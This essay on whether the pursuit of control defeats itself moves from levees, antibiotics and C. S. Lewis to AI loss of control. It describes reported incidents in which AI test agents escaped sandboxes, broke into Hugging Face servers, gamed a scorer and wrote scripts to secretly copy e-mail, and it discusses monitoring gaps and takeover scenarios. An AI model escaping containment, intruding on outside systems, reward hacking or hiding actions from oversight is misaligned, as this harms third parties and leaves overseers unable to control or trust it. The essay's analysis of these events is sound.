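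Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism, because he considers only safety measures that add parts. Engineers can often make a system safer without making it more complicated, for instance by designing plugs that fit only the right socket. Lifeboats save people even if no one predicted why the ship would sink. Perrow partly agrees, since he says most risky systems have become simpler or looser over time.

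Accidents called "inevitable" can also differ greatly in how often they happen. If 400 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the world should expect one every 25 years on average. If engineers cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, the average falls to one every 250 years. Meltdowns are inevitable in both cases, but nearly everyone would prefer the second.

### Bacteria that survive the drug

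Unlike a river behind a levee, bacteria evolve in response to the drugs used to control them. Suppose a patient carries 100 million bacteria, and one in every 10 million has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. The drug kills all but ten. If their number doubles every hour and nothing else stops them, there will be 100 million again within a day, all of them resistant. Usually the patient's immune system kills the survivors, but across millions of patients some always survive.

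This is why the early benefit in the streptomycin trial of 1948 largely faded. Many patients on the drug developed resistant tuberculosis, and after five years more than half of the patients in each group had died. Doctors soon found that giving a second drug at the same time greatly reduced resistance. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in a million resists the second, only about one in a trillion resists both.

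In 2025 the World Health Organization reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023. An international group of researchers estimated that resistance directly caused about 1.1 million deaths in 2021, meaning deaths that would not have occurred if the drugs had still worked. Someone whose infection resists every antibiotic is roughly where every patient was in 1930, so resistance mostly reverses part of the gain from antibiotics. It leaves people worse off than before antibiotics existed only where they have come to rely on the drugs, as they have for organ transplants.

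Not every target adapts, either. The bacterium behind strep throat is still treatable with penicillin after eighty years.

### Tomatoes that fit the machine

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that large technical systems have requirements that people must meet to keep them running. Cars need roads, fuel, garages and traffic police. Once people live twenty miles from work, they can no longer easily do without cars and the things cars require. Winner called it *reverse adaptation* when people adjust their goals to suit the means they have.

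Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a tomato harvester built by researchers at the University of California. The machine handled the fruit too roughly, so breeders developed tougher, less tasty tomatoes. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford, and the number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The remaining growers had more control over their harvest, but that control depended on having the machine, its spare parts, the right kind of tomato and enough land to pay for it.

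Dependence of this kind becomes dangerous when the system stops and the old way of doing things has gone. On 28 April 2025, the power failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Trains stopped, and card payments and many telephones failed. Hospitals kept going because they had generators to fall back on, and most people had power again by the next morning. Winner proposed that people deliberately disconnect from some systems for a while to find out what they depend on, though this would be much harder for a city than for a family.

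Depending on a system doesn't always reduce people's control. A family that relies on the waterworks for tap water might otherwise rely on a well, which can run dry or make them ill.

### Smallpox, aircraft and storms

In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was killing about 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. At 2 million a year, smallpox would have killed nearly 100 million people since then. The virus was well suited to eradication because it lived only in humans, caused an obvious rash and never evolved resistance to the vaccine.

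Even the eradication of smallpox had something like a levee effect. Countries stopped vaccinating, so most people alive today have no immunity. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially keep the virus. In 1978, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. A release today could kill far more people, though the death toll would have to be enormous to outweigh the lives that eradication has saved.

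Aviation is a better test of Bainbridge's and Perrow's arguments, since aircraft are highly automated and Perrow lists them among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Arnold Barnett and a colleague at MIT calculated that an airline passenger's risk of death per boarding fell almost 40-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The International Air Transport Association counted 244 deaths on board in about 40 million flights in 2024. Deaths vary a lot from year to year, and one Air India crash killed 260 people in June 2025.

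Added control caused accidents during this period. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane, and Boeing changed the software. Aviation has kept improving largely because investigators publish what went wrong and airlines everywhere have to act on it.

Deaths from natural disasters have also fallen. They averaged about 500,000 a year in the 1920s, when the world had about two billion people, and closer to 50,000 a year in the 2010s, when it had more than seven billion. The early figures are rough, and a few huge disasters account for most of those deaths. Annual deaths still vary widely. About 86,000 people died in 2023, mostly in the earthquake in Turkey and Syria, and about 17,000 died in 2024.

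The World Meteorological Organization found that yearly deaths from weather disasters fell from more than 50,000 in the 1970s to fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s, while reported economic losses rose about sevenfold. Some of the rise comes from better reporting and greater wealth, but it also fits the levee effect, since people have put more property where storms and floods can reach it. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. When another severe cyclone struck in 2020, Bangladesh moved more than 2 million people into shelters, and a few dozen died. Unlike levees, warnings and shelters save lives without making the land look safe to build on.

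### When added control backfires

This record shows that control does not always defeat itself. A levee or an autopilot backfires when it increases the damage from each failure by a larger factor than it reduces the number of failures. This is most likely when its success leads more people to rely on it, leaves them without a fallback, and makes the remaining failures affect everyone at once. Extra safety devices can also backfire by making failures more frequent if they interact in unforeseen ways, and antibiotics can do so if the bacteria evolve resistance.

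It also matters whether the people who create a danger are harmed by it. An airline loses customers when its planes crash, but a developer who sells houses behind a levee is paid long before a flood, and a doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic rarely meets the patient it later fails to cure. Perrow describes a reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting buildings. It cut its inspectors and insured riskier properties, and the public suffered more fires and explosions. The company still had the means to control the danger, but little reason to use them.

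### Jonas and the danger of success

In all these cases something eventually fails, but the philosopher Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, was more worried about technology that works. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), he argued that the danger of Bacon's programme comes from its success. A coal-fired power station that runs perfectly for forty years warms the climate the whole time. The more useful such technologies are, the more of them people build, and the larger their combined effect.

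Jonas thought this success had given people a power over nature that drives itself on, so that they can no longer easily stop using it. To regain control, he thought, they needed power over that power, which he expected to come from society as a whole rather than from wiser individuals. He wasn't asking for less control in general, and he even wondered whether an authoritarian government might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy. That suggestion worried many readers.

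CFCs show how a technology that removes one danger can create another. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. Because CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous, manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, before the science was complete, and later phased them out. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

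For decisions like this, Jonas proposed that when the stakes are high enough, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. Descartes had resolved to treat whatever he could doubt as if it were false. Jonas reversed this, saying people should treat a possible catastrophe they can doubt as if it were certain. He argued that large technical changes have more ways to go wrong than right and, unlike evolution, don't proceed in small steps that leave time for correction. They also gather momentum, so people are freest to change course at the start, when they know least. Above all, he thought nobody has the right to stake humanity's existence, because future people haven't agreed to the bet. He did allow a statesman to risk his nation's existence to save it from a terrible evil, but not to make a good life better.

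This rule can forbid too much. If we treat a possible catastrophe as certain, a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a one-in-two chance, and almost any new technology could conceivably end in disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Doing nothing also has risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option.

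Jonas can reply that his rule covers only realistic threats to humanity's existence or to what makes life human. This removes most of the absurd cases, so a farmer may build his greenhouse and a town its levee. But two such threats can still conflict. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation, and so might a government that misused the means of deflecting one. Giving priority to the bad prognosis doesn't help, because both prognoses are bad. To choose between them, people have to estimate how often large asteroids arrive and how likely such misuse is, the probabilities that the rule was meant to let them ignore.

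## Advanced AI: the hope of greater control and the fear of losing it

Bacon's research college was meant to bring about everything possible. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a civilisation that has nearly reached that goal *technologically mature*, meaning that its economic productivity and control over nature are "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Such a civilisation still couldn't break the laws of physics, but it could presumably prevent disease and bad harvests.

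Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity. Ten billion healthy, contented people who permanently stopped inventing things would have suffered one, because they would have given up most of what the future could hold. He doesn't value control for its own sake, since he also counts it as a catastrophe if a mature civilisation uses its power badly. Still, few people since Bacon have stated the aim of mastery in such general terms, and some of those who build AI have read Bostrom. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2015.

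The heads of AI companies mostly promise particular benefits. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested at Davos that AI could make it possible to double the human lifespan within five to ten years. In April, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of all disease might be about a decade away. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, Altman expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. By January 2026 Amodei sounded more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it.

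AI companies promise longer life and cures for incurable diseases, which were also on Bacon's list of wonders. The people making these promises also need investors, so the promises are poor evidence of what AI will do. They are better evidence of what the companies think the public wants, which seems to be relief from illness and drudgery more than mastery over nature in general.

### Results without reasons

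Bacon claimed that nobody can produce an effect without knowing its cause. Gunpowder and the compass were counterexamples, and so was aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Trained AI systems provide counterexamples on a much larger scale. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, was trained on roughly 170,000 known structures. A biologist can give it a new protein and often get the right shape back, but the program doesn't explain why the protein folds that way.

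In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei admitted that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work, and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This seems exaggerated, since people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but AI does differ from older technologies such as gunpowder in two ways. First, gunners could write down what was in their powder, while an AI system's method lies in billions of weights that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read, even if the developer has written down the training procedure. Second, gunpowder does much the same thing every time, whereas companies sell general AI systems for jobs on which nobody has tested them.

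If people don't know why a system works, they can't tell when it will stop working. *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) described a program for detecting skin cancer that was more likely to call a mole cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to put rulers next to moles that worry them, so the program had learned to use a clue that helps it classify old photographs but doesn't help when examining a patient directly.

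Bacon wanted rules that were both certain and free. Training an AI system is remarkably free, since much the same procedure can produce a chess player, a translator or a predictor of proteins. But it isn't certain, and it gives people power without the knowledge Bacon expected to accompany it. He might still have recognised the method of search, which is systematic and doesn't rely on lucky finds.

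Researchers are trying to recover the missing knowledge. Some study the weights directly, and others read the *chain of thought*, the working notes that many systems write while solving a problem. So far, neither method fully explains why a system did what it did.

### The bottle factory

In his 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener explains why fast machines make this kind of ignorance more dangerous. He retells the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water, doesn't know the spell that stops it, and nearly drowns. Wiener then imagines an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum production. The owner can switch the factory off at any time, but by the time he learns that he should have done so six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

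Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine in time had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The danger arises only when the purpose is wrong and people are too slow to correct it. A gardener, for example, can usually stop a badly programmed lawnmower before it does damage.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019) and compared the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell thinks more intelligence makes the problem worse, because a more intelligent machine finds more ways to satisfy the objective as literally stated and more ways to stop anyone from changing it. He proposed building machines that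 are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell and three colleagues explained why a robot built to serve its owner, but unsure what she wants, has a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose the robot is considering an action that she would value at +10 with probability 0.6 and at −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the plan, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

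The robot's reason to wait for its owner gets weaker as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure she would like the action, acting at once is worth 9.8, while waiting is worth about 9.7 if she presses the wrong button 2% of the time. Russell's design therefore works only if machines stay uncertain enough or people make few enough mistakes.

In November 2026 he was still challenging AI developers to explain how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

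### Losing control of what?

People use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time couldn't cause one. In September, a United Nations scientific panel used a broader definition, which could cover an event lasting only an afternoon. According to Hindustan Times, the panel described a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

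The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by Britain's AI Security Institute, counts even smaller events. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice June's total. The observatory relies on users' posts on X, so part of the rise may come from more people using AI agents, or from more people reporting problems in a month when a big one was in the news.

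Chin and colleagues complain that most such definitions concern control over the AI, when people ultimately care about control over their own lives. People can have the first without the second. For example, if thousands of people send AI-written fakes to a research journal, its editors may no longer be able to pick out the good papers, even though every AI did what its user asked.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the same thing happening to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. For example, a government that gets €80 of every €100 of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If AI systems take over most of the work, and the government gets €90 of every €100 from the few companies that own those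 systems, it has much less reason to care about its citizens and much more to please the companies. This can happen without any machine rebelling, and each firm that replaces its staff may be acting sensibly. People who have lost influence over the economy then find it harder to defend their influence over the state.

Citizens would still have their votes, which might protect their influence. Norway's government has drawn much of its income from oil for decades and still answers to its voters. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs people to teach, nurse and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence, but they don't measure the process or show how fast it would happen or whether people could reverse it.

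According to Chin and colleagues, people must meet four conditions to be in control. They must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working feedback loop and enough responses to satisfy Ashby's law. Anyone or anything that works for them must have goals that agree with theirs where it matters. A delivery company, for example, doesn't mind if a driver also wants to learn the guitar, as long as he does it after work. Nobody meets all four conditions perfectly, so Chin and colleagues hold that nobody has absolute control over anything.

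### An order nobody can follow

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also thinks full control of advanced AI is impossible, but he draws a much darker conclusion. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" If the car takes this literally, it stops in the middle of the motorway. If it has more sense, it pulls over when it is safe. If it understands people well, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest area. A car that thinks it knows best might take him to a gym without waiting for an order. As the car relies more on its own judgement, it avoids more of the passenger's mistakes, but he has less control over it.

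He adds a logical puzzle about an AI that must follow every order. If someone tells it "Disobey!", it fails whatever it does. But no employee could follow that order either, and employers still get most of what they ask for. If control means reliably achieving attainable goals, an order that nobody could carry out doesn't show that control of AI is impossible.

Most of Yampolskiy's argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasonably argues that anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems. But even if nobody can control it, people may be able to control weaker systems and could decide not to build the stronger one. Yampolskiy accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. He also expects technical progress to make the hardest case unavoidable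 eventually, but this is a forecast of what people will do, which can't be proved mathematically.

Yampolskiy's claim that safety cannot be partial where extinction is possible is also doubtful. If safeguards leave a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. Lowering the annual risk to 0.1% raises that chance to about 90%. He could answer that even 0.1% a year adds up to near certainty over ten thousand years. That is true if the rate never falls, but a century gives people time to lower it.

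His argument is stronger when he says that people may get only one attempt at the hardest case, which would rule out learning by trial and error.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a restricted virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used weaker safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

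The agents got around the isolation through an internal service that many of them could reach. They used it as a message board, found ways onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for developers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some later took over a research cluster at OpenAI.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their chains of thought was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

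Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat, and most of them soon had the answers they needed. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether an answer came from solving the task properly, and they kept hacking for days. This could not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who saw no sign of malice and said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggests that the AI didn't know it was hacking. This is harder to accept, because in transcripts OpenAI has published, one agent notes that attacking an outside company is arguably unauthorised, and then returns to its goal of finding a solution.

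### Which conditions failed

OpenAI met one of Chin and colleagues' four conditions throughout. It could still set and change its goals, and it began to stop the tests once it noticed something was wrong. It later locked away the model responsible for most of the attack.

Its control loop worked badly, mainly because of poor sensing. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. But the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Their repairs happened to wipe it, but the tests restarted, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

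OpenAI also had too few ways to respond. Its staff blocked the routes they knew about while hundreds of agents, working at computer speed, looked for others. The company now says it needs safeguards that operate as fast as the agents. The shortage was partly OpenAI's own choice, because it had stronger safeguards than the ones it used in the test.

The agents' goals also differed from OpenAI's, because they pursued a passing score while the company wanted to measure their skill. Developers call this *reward hacking*, and it often begins in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had rewarded it.

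Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and alignment that fits this well. An agent with more ways to solve a problem also has more ways to solve it that its owner would strongly object to. OpenAI found that agents using extremely high reasoning effort were the main cause of the incident.

This was not a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's standard, since OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. By the United Nations panel's standard, OpenAI lost control for more than a week. Hugging Face also lost control of some of its servers to a test it had never agreed to take part in.

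Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, takes the most alarmed view. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It mainly lacked agents that saw people as obstacles and an ambition to take over completely. These are large differences, but they concern the agents' aims more than their abilities, and OpenAI had not chosen the aims these agents did have.

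### Pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October.

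During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to escape from its own sandboxes. They succeeded, partly through previously unknown software flaws, which engineers then repaired. This is how a control loop should work, although such tests reveal only the escape routes that today's agents can find. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found more weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

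On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI says it is uncertain of the cause, but Hindustan Times quotes its guess that the behaviour may have come from training models to resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If so, this is a small case of a safety measure creating a new danger, as Perrow would have expected.

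By December 2026, American politicians had not agreed on what to do about advanced AI. President Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" because he wanted to keep the country's lead over China. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the Democrats, due to retake Congress in the new year, thought the speed of AI development required action. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies had been quick to contain their agents but were still falling behind at detecting a loss of control.

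### A wish for mastery, a race or a bad test?

A faulty test explains much of what happened in July. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore nearly fifty times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as any other. If OpenAI had removed those tasks, given the agents an accepted way to give up, and kept its usual safeguards on, the attack might not have happened.

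But customers will also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and nobody wants an agent that attacks another company when it gets stuck. The test explains how the agents escaped better than it explains why they tried. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also cites researchers who say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

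The test also can't explain why companies build systems they fear losing control of, but competition can. The Spectator calls it a strong argument that if one company doesn't build superintelligence, someone else will. Altman already reasoned similarly in 2015, when he told Elon Musk in an email that probably nobody could stop AI and that it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. They helped found OpenAI later that year.

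If competition is the main cause, AI companies are like the two ski resorts with their snow cannons, and should want an agreement to slow down. Consistent with this, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. But calling for one requires little sacrifice, as does an 11-day pause, and Hindustan Times complains that AI companies never seem to follow through themselves.

Competition doesn't explain how the race began. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind, which later became part of Google, set out to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. They had hardly any rivals, and few investors took the idea seriously. Their goal sounds like a wish for mastery, though curiosity and ordinary ambition could have produced the same slogan. Most likely, a few people with very large hopes started the race, and competition now pushes even those who are worried to hurry.

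### The sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI will escape control in the way many researchers fear. They compare it to electricity, which changed the world over decades as people worked out how to use it. They argue that intelligence isn't the same as power, because what a system can do depends on the access people give it, and that businesses give access slowly where mistakes are expensive. They would control AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-outs.

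The July incident is partly evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption gave no protection, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke into another company. But many of the failures were ordinary. One team's observation never reached the managers who needed it, and the agents found Hugging Face passwords publicly available on the internet. OpenAI has mostly responded with the kind of repairs that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

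They also argue that competition can reward safety, and point to self-driving cars, where companies that had serious accidents have dropped out while a more careful one has grown. This works when customers notice the harm and can go elsewhere. In July, most of the harm outside OpenAI was to Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a broader attack in an October 2026 essay in Prospect. He thinks people who argue about the probability of extinction have already accepted the industry's framing. He says the companies have taught the public to see AI as the work of geniuses, too powerful for outsiders to understand, and that warnings of doom support this picture as much as promises of paradise do. Meanwhile, AI already displaces workers, uses other people's writing without permission and gives a few firms enormous power. Ball calls artificial general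 intelligence, the industry's name for an AI that can match people at any mental task, an arbitrary collection of abilities that companies can measure and sell.

Some of this criticism is mistaken. Wiener had no AI company when he gave his warning in 1960, so not all the warnings come from people with something to sell. A system can also escape control, under any of the definitions above, without being conscious or generally intelligent. Ball says that the real successes have come from programs that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2. This claim was already hard to defend when he wrote it, because the most capable general models were solving complicated problems in many fields, and some had broken into Hugging Face.

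His worry about corporate power is stronger, and it resembles Kulveit and colleagues' fear about governments that depend on AI companies for income. He is also right that the public relies too much on the industry's account of itself. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side of the July incident comes from the company's records. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and left out how well the safeguards had worked. The two organisations took no payment and praised the access they had. But The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which would also cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, could take weeks or months.

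## Whether controlling AI continues the drive for mastery

OpenAI responded to the July incident by trying to control its agents better. Heidegger, who thought that the will to master technology grows as technology slips from human control, would have seen this as part of the problem. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar C. S. Lewis developed a similar worry into an argument that the last step in conquering nature would be to decide what later people value, and that whoever took this step would leave the human race subject to chance.

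### Lewis and the Conditioners

Lewis's argument has five steps:

1. What people call man's power over nature is really a power of some people over others. His examples are the aeroplane, the wireless and contraception. The owners of an aeroplane can refuse to carry someone, and an enemy can use one to bomb him.
2. It is also a power of earlier generations over later ones. If one age could make its descendants whatever it liked, they would be weaker than their ancestors, however wonderful their machines, because that age would already have settled how they would use them.
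3. Human nature is the last part of nature to conquer. When science can produce any conscience to order, a few hundred "Conditioners" will decide what billions of people think is right and wrong.
4. The Conditioners can't let their own sense of duty guide them in this, because one of the things they have to decide is whether people should go on having a sense of duty.
5. That leaves them only their impulses, which come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. So chance rules the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else.

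Earlier teachers had power over children too, but in Lewis's view they passed on a standard that they also had to obey. He calls it the *Tao*, a Chinese word for "the Way", and thinks that moral traditions all over the world recognise it. He compares these teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and people who only want to produce useful attitudes to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

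If the argument works, it strongly supports the claim that pursuing complete control defeats itself. Levees and autopilots do damage when something fails, but even when the Conditioners' technique works perfectly, the future still depends on chance influences on them, such as how well they slept.

Lewis exaggerates in the first step of his argument. Lewisiana reproduces an angry note in which the novelist Ayn Rand objected that giving people new knowledge is not the same as gaining power over them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long reply to Lewis, argues more calmly for a similar point, that selling someone a plane ticket gives her an extra choice and is very different from bombing her. But he thinks Lewis is broadly right that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

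Lewis knew that nobody could yet produce consciences to order. Plato and Locke had drawn up elaborate plans for raising children, and Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children were too obstinate to follow such plans. Nobody can produce human consciences to order today either, but AI developers come closer with AI systems, which they shape by training. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though far from certain, that some people now alive will end up in roughly the Conditioners' position, able to fix the values that guide the future.

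Carlsmith mainly disagrees with Lewis's claim that the Conditioners would have nothing but impulse to guide them. Someone who could rewrite her own values might ask whether to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty. She can answer no, because she loves joy now and doesn't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that she is using her love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith replies that people must judge with the values they have, and that being able to change a value later doesn't cancel it now. In the same way, someone who could make the word "dog" mean "cat" starting tomorrow can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

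Lewis's answer, as Smilde summarises the book's second chapter in *C. S. Lewis*, is that no statement of fact, such as "this will preserve society", can show that society ought to be preserved. On this view, "I love joy" is also just a fact, and it can't show what anyone ought to do. But a mother who loves her child feeds him without first deducing from her love that she ought to. Conditioners who still cared about people would also have a motive, whether or not a philosopher could prove it correct. Lewis can fairly say that nothing guarantees they would care, but believing in an objective moral law doesn't guarantee it either, since the inquisitors believed in one.

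### Power over nature, power over people

Lewis conceded that the gains from conquering nature might outweigh the losses at every step before the last. He compared people who would take that last step to an Irishman who found that a new stove halved his fuel bill and concluded that two stoves would eliminate it.

The German philosophers Horkheimer and Adorno (2002), writing at about the same time, saw no such harmless stretch. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which first appeared in print in Amsterdam in 1947, they wanted to explain why humanity was sinking into barbarism when it should have been progressing. In the opening essay, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they argue that people study nature to learn "how to use it to dominate wholly both it and human beings".

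Horkheimer and Adorno see labour as one link between dominating nature and dominating people. Homer's Odysseus looks out from his castle over a countryside full of fires, and goes to bed in peace because his herdsmen and servants are keeping watch. He can control things from a distance only because he commands people. Another link is the habit of treating individuals as interchangeable. A scientist treats a laboratory rabbit as a specimen that any other rabbit could replace, and an employer may come to see workers similarly. The employer no longer asks about their family background, but they have to shape their talents to fit what sells. Horkheimer and Adorno also think that people become estranged from whatever they gain power over.

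Odysseus is an awkward example because he commanded his servants with very little mastery over nature. Horkheimer and Adorno accept that domination is that old, and find it in Genesis and the Greek myths, but this makes it hard to say what Bacon added. Machines have also removed some of the need to command people, since a household with a washing machine doesn't need a laundry maid.

AI might completely separate the two kinds of power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that could leave people worse off than Odysseus's servants, because Odysseus had to keep his servants fed and reasonably loyal.

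None of these writers wanted to abolish science. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) disputes the common reading of Horkheimer and Adorno as enemies of reason. Lewis denied that he was attacking science, and hoped for a kind of science that would explain things without explaining them away.

### The pope on total control

Pope Leo XIV devotes a chapter of his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to technology and dominance. He uses his predecessor Francis's phrase "technocratic paradigm" for the habit of making decisions by efficiency, control and profit alone. He says people who think this way believe a full life means having more, reducing weakness, and "eliminating uncertainty and exerting total control". They see illness, old age and other limits mainly as defects to correct, although people often mature through them.

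This is very close to the claim that modern technology treats dependence on chance as a defect. But the encyclical is milder than Marres makes it sound. Leo says it is right to relieve suffering, and even that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. He doesn't say where relieving suffering ends and the wish for total control begins. A drug that prevented dementia would presumably count as relief, but one that doubled the human lifespan could be either.

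Leo is clearer about alignment. He thinks making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral, because their view will become an invisible part of systems everyone uses. This is the same worry Lewis had about the Conditioners, but Leo adds a political remedy, which is that people should be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly.

Carlsmith points out that any such remedy is limited, because even a worldwide, democratic decision would involve very few of the people it affected if it fixed values for good. If 130 million people are born every year for the next million years, the 8 billion people now alive would be deciding for about 16,000 times as many. Letting more people take part today helps, but whether later generations can change the decision matters more.

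### Trusting neither nature nor intelligence

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith also looks for the wish for mastery among the people who fear AI most. He reconstructs the outlook of writers such as Bostrom and especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

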